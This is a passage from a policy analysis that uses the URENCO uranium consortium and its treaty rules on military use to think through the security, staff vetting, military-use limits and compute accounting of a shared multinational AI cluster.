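Thiergart said companies do not publicly state their level. She estimated most frontier laboratories were finishing Level 2 and moving into Level 3, with perhaps a few starting on Level 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts frontier companies at roughly Level 3. Neither estimate comes from the companies, so a consortium that hired one of them to run its cluster should ask for an independent inspection before accepting a claimed level.

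There is more agreement that laboratories have not reached Level 5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says current best practice falls short of that level, and expects it to do so until after AI systems can automate AI research, unless laboratories change course. The task force wants American laboratories to be able to switch to Level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. In a proposal for the Institute for Progress, researchers behind the RAND report call for a national effort to reach Level 5.

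The members of a new joint cluster could build the strictest security measures into its buildings from the start, which would give it an advantage over existing laboratories. They would have good reason to do so, because a cluster holding models that could help with cyberattacks would attract foreign intelligence services, which Level 3 is not designed to stop.

A member state's own intelligence service might try to copy a model. It could legitimately place staff at the cluster, and the host government would control the land around the site. Security that treats every member as trustworthy would therefore fail to guard against some of the people best placed to copy a model.

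If the cluster ran only open-weight models for hospitals and public agencies, the members could spend much less on protecting the weights, because anyone could download them. The members would still have to protect patient records and keep the service running.

### Common rules for staff and contractors

URENCO's founders left security to each state under Annex II of the Treaty of Almelo, but an AI consortium would need more detailed common rules. In another study, RAND examined seven American security regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, for lessons that AI laboratories could use. A consortium would have to make similar rules work under several governments instead of one.

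The member states could start with a common standard for vetting. Each would check its own citizens, but all would ask the same questions and record the results in the same way. The checks would have to continue after hiring, because even a perfect background check on their first day might have found nothing on Ding or Khan. Ding's first known uploads came three years after he joined Google, and Khan offered his services to Pakistan more than two years after he joined FDO.

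Later checks should cover outside jobs, companies and large payments. Ding accepted a post as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up in June 2022, at 100,000 yuan a month, while he still worked for Google. Nationality would be a poor substitute for such checks, particularly in a field that recruits internationally. According to The Wire China, an earlier American campaign against Chinese espionage led to mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin.

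Subcontractors should follow the same rules as the operator's staff. Khan worked for one, and a cluster would have many, including firms that repair chips, maintain cooling systems and test models. Their contracts could let every member inspect them and could require them to replace any worker who lost clearance. Some small suppliers would refuse these terms or charge more. The operator could give them work that never brings them near the weights or the members' data.

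Restricting access to people who need it would work best for model weights. Most people who use a model don't need its weights, so the operator can let them query it through an interface that doesn't permit copying. Only a small group would need direct access. The operator could require two people from different member countries to approve any export of the weights, so that a thief would need an accomplice from another member country. Training methods are harder to protect this way, because researchers make progress by learning from each other's experiments. Ding worked on clusters, so even a strict need-to-know rule would have let him see some of what he took.

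The members would also need to agree in advance on how to investigate suspected thefts. Although Google, Ding and the FBI were all in the United States, agents reached him only a day before his flight. In a consortium, a suspect might work in one country for a company from another, and copy data stored in a third. The agreement should name the police force that leads in each situation and let the other members send investigators. Every member should receive a copy of the access records, so that the evidence would survive if a court lost its file, as happened in the Netherlands.

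Shared criminal laws would also help. The espionage charges against Ding failed over whether he meant to benefit a government, and a consortium may never learn who a thief's customers are. Members could make it a crime to copy protected weights without authorisation, whoever was meant to benefit. They could also give a second member the right to prosecute if a procedural problem kept the first from prosecuting.

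Finally, the operator should be required to act on warnings. After any unexplained copying, it could suspend the person's access and check everything they had copied before closing the case, and someone from another member country should review the decision. If Google had searched all of Ding's uploads on 8 December, it would have found thousands of pages instead of 66 files. Employees also need a way to report colleagues to someone outside their own company, since Veerman's employer had an interest in keeping his suspicions quiet. The operator would have to tell every member about a serious suspicion within a day or so, even if it later proved wrong.

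### Intelligence that members won't share

Governments may refuse to share what they know about staff. A warning could reveal an informant or an intercepted message, and privacy law might forbid sending a personal file abroad. A member state could instead veto a person's appointment to the most sensitive posts without explaining why.

A government could abuse its power to reject candidates by keeping out a rival's researchers. Vetoes would also shrink the pool of candidates. If each member independently rejected 2% of suitable people, three members would exclude about 6% and ten members about 18%. Members could limit vetoes to the few jobs with direct access to model weights, and let a panel of judges with security clearance hear appeals in private.

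A government might still stay silent because it preferred to watch the suspect, as Lubbers claimed the CIA did with Khan. No vetting agreement can prevent this. The consortium would need controls that work even when it doesn't know whom to suspect, such as limits on outgoing data and approval by two people.

### More sites and more people

The other objection is that additional sites and nationalities create more ways to steal the models. This is largely right, though the number of people with access probably matters more than the number of nationalities. Suppose each person with direct access to the weights has a 1 in 2,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. With 50 such people at one site, the chance of a theft is about 2.5% a year. If three sites each have 50, it rises to about 7%. If one team of 50 serves all three sites, it stays at about 2.5%.

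The real rate is unknown, and a larger consortium would also attract more outside attackers. Still, the members could reduce the added risk by keeping the team small and storing the weights at only some of the sites that have chips, though they would give up some security of supply. A reasonable compromise might be to keep one copy of the most dangerous models in each of two countries and make ordinary models available at every site.

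Supporters of a joint project can reply that partners would check one another, since a leak at one site would harm them all. Two past cases give this some support. An outsider's tip exposed Ding after Google had closed its inquiry, and a German broadcaster made Khan's theft public years after the Dutch authorities learned of Veerman's suspicions. People outside an organisation may be more willing to pursue a warning that would embarrass those inside it.

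But URENCO's founders lacked the power to make such checks, so an AI consortium's members would need the right to visit any site without notice and examine its access records. Inspectors might steal something too, so they should be able to see the records but not read the weights. Each member could also send a team to attempt a mock theft at another's site, in line with RAND's advice to have outsiders test a laboratory's defences. If a site failed, the other members should be able to remove its copy of the weights without the host's consent until it fixed the problem.

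## Limits on military use

Vetting and inspections guard against a member secretly taking shared technology, but a member may also want to use it openly for its armed forces. This possibility existed at URENCO from the start, because Britain had nuclear weapons and its two partners did not. In June 2026 the company announced that the British government had asked it to support the production of submarine fuel.

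### What Articles VI and VII cover

Article VI(1) of the Treaty of Almelo, in the text that the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office published, requires the three governments to ensure that information, equipment and nuclear material from the collaboration do not help any state without nuclear weapons to make, acquire or gain control over them. The governments also may not encourage or induce such a state to do so. Article VI(2) bars the joint enterprises, now URENCO, from producing "weapons grade uranium for the manufacture of nuclear weapons" or other nuclear explosives.

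Neither rule bans all military use. Article VI(1) is about new nuclear-weapon states, and Britain was not one, because it had tested its first bomb in 1952. Article VI(2) applies only to the joint enterprises and only to uranium for explosives.

| Activity | Does Article VI forbid it? |
|---|---|
| The partners help a state without nuclear weapons to build one | Yes, under VI(1) |
| URENCO makes weapons-grade uranium for British warheads | Yes, under VI(2) |
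| URENCO makes weapons-grade uranium for British submarine reactors | No |
| Britain makes weapons-grade uranium for warheads in its own plant | No |

Article VII requires safeguards to check that the governments keep these promises. The procedures differ by country because they must be consistent with each state's international obligations. The article lists the inspection system of Euratom (the European nuclear community), the British government's own accounting measures, and any arrangements a state has agreed with the IAEA. The partners must also consult and visit one another to make sure the procedures work.

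Britain has since left Euratom, and its safeguards now rest on a voluntary agreement with the IAEA. *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), an analysis on the blog of the International Panel on Fissile Materials research network, concludes that the Treaty of Almelo would keep URENCO's Capenhurst plant open to IAEA safeguards. But if the plant made military material, Britain could legally withdraw that material from safeguards.

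### The British request

Britain made highly enriched uranium in a diffusion plant at Capenhurst until 1962 and has relied on the United States for it ever since. The United States stopped producing it in 1992 and now fuels its own navy from surplus stocks. The International Panel on Fissile Materials links the British plan to doubts about future American supplies. If that is right, dependence on a single American supplier has led Britain to ask URENCO for help with defence, just as it helped bring the company's founders together.

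The UK government told parliament in November 2024 that it was exploring how to restore a fuel cycle for defence reactors. It promised to respect the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its own 1995 moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons, according to the UK Parliament's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024). On 29 June 2026 URENCO announced that it had received a formal request for support. The company later told a German newspaper that the request concerned Capenhurst and that the idea had come from the government, according to taz's *Deutscher Urananreicherer*.

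The Dutch foreign minister told parliament in a letter on the day of the announcement that Britain, when URENCO was founded, had reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence (*Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, Berendsen, 2026). He said URENCO was therefore obliged ("gehouden") to cooperate. He considered this compatible with international law and said that the British plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies.

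None of the treaty's seventeen articles contains an express British reservation. Britain's freedom follows from what Article VI omits, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials found it unclear whether anyone had documented a reservation at the time. The treaty offers even less support for a duty to cooperate, and Berendsen cited no provision for it. The most likely basis is the duty to supply in Article III(1)(b), which covers "all orders for uranium enrichment services" from customers in a member state and makes no exception for armed forces. That duty could require URENCO to enrich uranium for the navy in its own plant, but it would not obviously require the company to help Britain build a separate one.

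The Dutch government also gave an assurance that only Capenhurst would take part, according to *Den Haag hängt mit drin* in the German newspaper junge Welt. The newspaper reported that deliveries to the British forces could start on 1 September, but Berendsen's letter contains no such date. Laka, a Dutch group critical of nuclear power, accused Berendsen of abandoning the strict separation of civil and military uses.

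Germany responded in July, when the state secretary Rita Schwarzelühr-Sutter answered questions from the opposition party Die Linke. She wrote that the plans complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty of Almelo, and that Britain did not intend to use uranium enriched in Germany, according to Dagens PS's *Tyskland kan köpa uranjätte för 44 miljarder*. Her assurance covered uranium but not know-how. URENCO's research arm is in Gronau, and neither she nor the company would tell taz whether the research arm would provide services or knowledge to the British programme. The state ministry that supervises nuclear plants there did not know.

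### Could the partners refuse?

If URENCO built a major new installation to enrich uranium for British military use as part of the collaboration, the Joint Committee would have to approve the site, so either of Britain's partners could veto it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials thinks the partners would be unlikely to accept military production in the existing plant, because they founded URENCO for commercial work.

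It considers a separate British plant more practical. Article III(1)(a) bars the founding states only from commercial enrichment outside the partnership, and making fuel for a navy is not commercial. The committee's veto over exports applies to equipment leaving the three countries, so it would not cover centrifuges delivered to a British site. A Die Linke member of the Bundestag has argued that the treaty's unanimity rule gives Germany a veto, but the rule applies only to decisions that the committee has the power to make.

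The panel infers that the treaties give the partners no legal power to prevent such a plant, but Article IV(2) makes this less certain than the panel's analysis suggests. It allows a government to use information it receives through the collaboration only for the collaboration's purposes, "except as may otherwise be agreed". Britain could use its own older centrifuge designs freely, but a modern machine contains decades of joint work, so the Netherlands or Germany could argue that using it in a national defence plant needs their agreement. Britain could reply that they agreed in 1970, if the reservation that Berendsen described exists in writing. Neither the Netherlands nor Germany has raised the argument so far.

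The centrifuges would probably come from ETC, which URENCO owns jointly with Orano. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the Treaty of Cardiff prohibits plants in France from making weapons-grade uranium for weapons but sets no such limit for Britain. The treaty's guarantee of centrifuge supply would not cover a British military plant, so ETC could decline the order.

The panel argues that the Netherlands, Germany or France could block the sale through the votes of ETC's owners. This seems too strong for the Netherlands and Germany. One shareholder's directors cannot block a decision of URENCO's board, and the German government has no shares in URENCO, though it could presumably refuse export licences for parts from ETC's site in Jülich. France is in a stronger position because it controls Orano, but it has little reason to object, since its own submarines run on uranium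 from the ETC centrifuges at Georges Besse II.

### Germany's plan to buy a third of URENCO

In November 2026 an unexplained €4 billion item for stakes in energy companies appeared in Germany's draft budget for 2027. dpa-AFX's *'Welt': Bund könnte Eons und RWEs Anteil an Urenco für 4 Milliarden* (2026) relays a report that the money was for the third of URENCO owned by RWE and E.ON. The two companies, which declined to comment, had long wanted to sell because of Germany's exit from nuclear power, and were reportedly also uneasy about URENCO's growing military role.

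Reuters' *L'Allemagne envisagerait de racheter les participations de RWE et d'E.ON* cites three sources who said that Berlin wanted more influence over European nuclear deterrence. One of them said that talks with Britain and the Netherlands had begun but that no deal was likely before mid-2027. Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan* gives a more defensive motive, citing *Handelsblatt*, whose government sources said that Britain had asked Germany to act and that there was American interest in a stake. The Bundestag was due to take its final vote on the budget in the week of 23 November.

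Buying RWE and E.ON's third of URENCO would give the German government the right to appoint directors, which it now lacks. It would then have a better chance of restricting URENCO's defence work, though its reported motives for buying suggest that it would support that work instead. RWE and E.ON had no right to exclude their share of the company from military business, so selling was the only straightforward way for them to end their involvement in it.

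### Three rules for a shared cluster

A government with a share in an AI cluster would soon want to use it for national security. Its intelligence service might have the joint model translate intercepted messages, a cyber unit might search foreign software for weaknesses, and a weapons laboratory might run design calculations. The founding agreement could forbid the joint enterprise from doing such work, forbid every member from doing it, or let members that object opt out.

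A military-use ban that applied only to the joint enterprise would be closest to Article VI(2). The operator would refuse military jobs and would not train models for military purposes, but each member could use its own equipment as it liked. Governments could agree to this fairly easily, since it would not restrict their armed forces. If the model's weights stayed on the shared cluster, the ban would keep military users away from it. If every member had a copy, a defence ministry could adapt the model on its own chips in days. Under Almelo, by contrast, Britain has to build or convert an enrichment plant before it can use the same freedom.

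A ban that binds every member would also apply to copies held at home. But a ban on all military use would exclude most of the countries that might join, because their armed forces will want AI for logistics, maintenance and planning. A narrower ban on help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would be more likely to win agreement, because most states have already renounced these weapons and would give up little.

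Cyber operations are harder to limit. A model that searches a hospital's software for flaws does the same work whether its user means to repair them or exploit them. Banning the search would deprive members of the kind of defensive tool they lost with Mythos 5. The rule would have to govern what users do with the results, for example by requiring them to report flaws to the software's maker within a fixed time. Intelligence services would probably resist that, since they sometimes want to keep a flaw secret.

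An opt-out is more flexible, and the German and Dutch assurances about URENCO already resemble one. Suppose three members each host 30,000 chips, and one assigns 6,000 of its chips to military work. If it moves the civil jobs from those chips to its partners' sites, each partner gives up 3,000 chips. The partners have then supported the military work, even though none of it ran on their chips. The same could happen at URENCO if Almelo and Gronau took over civil orders to free capacity at Capenhurst. An effective opt-out would therefore count the 6,000 chips against the member's own allotment.

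Even then, the objectors would have helped pay for the model that the military uses. They could refuse to fund further training on military data, but the model's general abilities would still come from the joint training run. A government that could not accept this would have to keep the weights on the shared cluster or stay out of the project.

### Does a model have a military grade?

All these rules need a line between permitted and forbidden use. For uranium, that line can be an enrichment level, which an inspector can measure from a sample. Uranium counts as highly enriched above 20% uranium-235, according to Bulin's *Shariy hints that the UK will transfer uranium for nuclear weapons*, a fact-check for a Ukrainian news site. The UK Government's *Civil nuclear fuel use* (2026) sets the same figure as the upper limit for civil reactors.

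A model has no comparable measurement. The same weights can summarise medical records or intelligence reports. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make this a large part of their case against applying nuclear models to AI. They describe AI as a general-purpose technology whose most common uses will be commercial or non-weapon military ones. They add that governments cannot withhold any input to AI as they can withhold enriched uranium, since chips get smuggled and knowledge can be copied indefinitely. They also argue that the advantage from AI rises gradually with performance, whereas a state either has nuclear weapons or does not.

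The point about inputs weakens a comparison with URENCO less than one with the whole non-proliferation system, because a consortium can decide who may use its own chips without keeping chips from the rest of the world. The generality of AI is a much more serious problem, because a clause on military use would need a clear boundary between military and civilian uses.

The boundary for uranium is also less clear than enrichment percentages suggest. British submarine reactors use weapons-grade uranium, so inspectors cannot tell by measuring a batch whether it is for a reactor or a warhead. The International Panel on Fissile Materials points out that Britain would need additional measures to prove that it was keeping its moratorium. At that grade, inspectors have to track the material and check how its owner uses it. They face this problem with a small part of the world's uranium, whereas the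 operator of a compute cluster would face it with nearly every job.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defends the comparison in another way. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the ways they use the comparison do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. It provides concepts for describing rivalry between states, makes it possible to discuss ambitious proposals, and shows what is likely to fail. She considers it useful even to find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a good reason to study Article VI, but it doesn't justify a clause that merely replaces "weapons grade uranium" with "military AI".

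### Accounting for uranium and for chip-hours

Safeguards on uranium depend heavily on material accounting. Inspectors take a plant's opening stock, add what arrived, and subtract what left and what remains. The result should be zero apart from measurement errors. If a plant's stock does not change and it receives 1,000 kg of natural uranium containing 7.1 kg of uranium-235, it should send out about 97 kg of fuel enriched to 5% uranium-235 and 903 kg of tails at 0.25%. The fuel contains about 4.85 kg of uranium-235 and the tails about 2.25 kg, which together account for the 7.1 kg.

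If the fuel cylinders hold only 87 kg, 10 kg of uranium is missing. An operator might hide this by adding 10 kg of natural uranium, which would restore the total weight. But the plant would still be missing about 0.43 kg of uranium-235, so inspectors calculate a separate balance for that isotope.

Even a small percentage error is a large quantity of uranium in a big plant. An error of 0.1% on 10,000 tonnes of natural uranium is 10 tonnes. The balance also misses uranium that was never recorded, which an operator could enrich and remove in secret. The IAEA therefore supplements the accounts with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images.

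A cluster's operator could keep a similar account of computing time. A site with 30,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If members' jobs used 19.2 million, repairs took 1.1 million and chips stood idle for 1 million, 300,000 chip-hours would be unexplained. That equals about 417 chips running all month, and the members would have good reason to ask who had used that time.

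To judge the possible harm, they could convert the missing chip-hours into operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice, 300,000 chip-hours amount to about 4.3 × 10²³ operations. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The missing time is about 4% of that threshold, too little to train a frontier model secretly.

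Adapting an existing model can take far less compute than training a frontier model. The training run by Muennighoff and colleagues took about 7 chip-hours, so the unexplained time in this example would be enough for more than 40,000 such runs. An account accurate enough to reveal a hidden frontier training run could therefore fail to reveal the adaptation of a civil model for military use.

The comparison with uranium also fails in a more basic way. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so nothing goes missing as it does when uranium-235 is taken from a plant. Even a perfect record of which job used each chip-hour would not show whether a translation job served a hospital or an intelligence service.

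### What monitoring could show today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 methods for monitoring and controlling AI hardware and rates how close each is to practical use. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power and network traffic for billing, so a joint operator could keep the same records from its first day. Physical inspection is also ready, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

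Software can recognise some kinds of work from these records. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power consumption and memory traffic. Researchers have not systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. False alarms would be a problem even without disguise. If 20 of 1,000 jobs were undeclared training runs, and a classifier was right for 95% of those and 95% of the rest, it would flag 19 of the training runs and 49 other jobs, so fewer than three in ten alarms would be correct.

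Meters inside the chips could give more reliable counts. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and firmware can access them. No working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. A consortium that bought its first cluster now would have to operate it without them.

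None of the 20 methods detects a military purpose directly. The closest would use a protected processor to certify which data went into a training run, or the conditions under which a model operates. Members could then check, for example, that a run had used only an approved set of medical records, without reading them. But this method also needs several years of development, and training a model on approved data does not prevent a user from asking it a military question.

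Members could limit military use more effectively by regulating who uses the cluster. The operator would verify each customer's identity, and defence ministries, intelligence services and their contractors would have separate accounts. Members could ban those accounts, limit them to named tasks, or count their use against the member's own allotment. A civil ministry might still pass work to the army, so cleared inspectors from other members would need to examine a sample of jobs. Intelligence services would be unlikely to allow inspection of their own jobs, so they would have to use national machines.

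For the most dangerous models, the members could combine these account rules with central storage of the weights. Nobody could then run the model elsewhere, so the ban on the enterprise would achieve most of what a ban on members is meant to. For ordinary models with copies in every country, the members would mostly have to trust each other's promises about use at home. It would be more honest to permit defence uses that they know they cannot detect, and to ban only uses for weapons of mass destruction and unauthorised attacks on other countries' systems.

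Any member that insists on an exception should have to state it in the published agreement, including the uses it covers and the help that member may demand from the operator. Berendsen described Britain's reservation to Dutch members of parliament on the day URENCO announced the request, 56 years after the treaty was signed.
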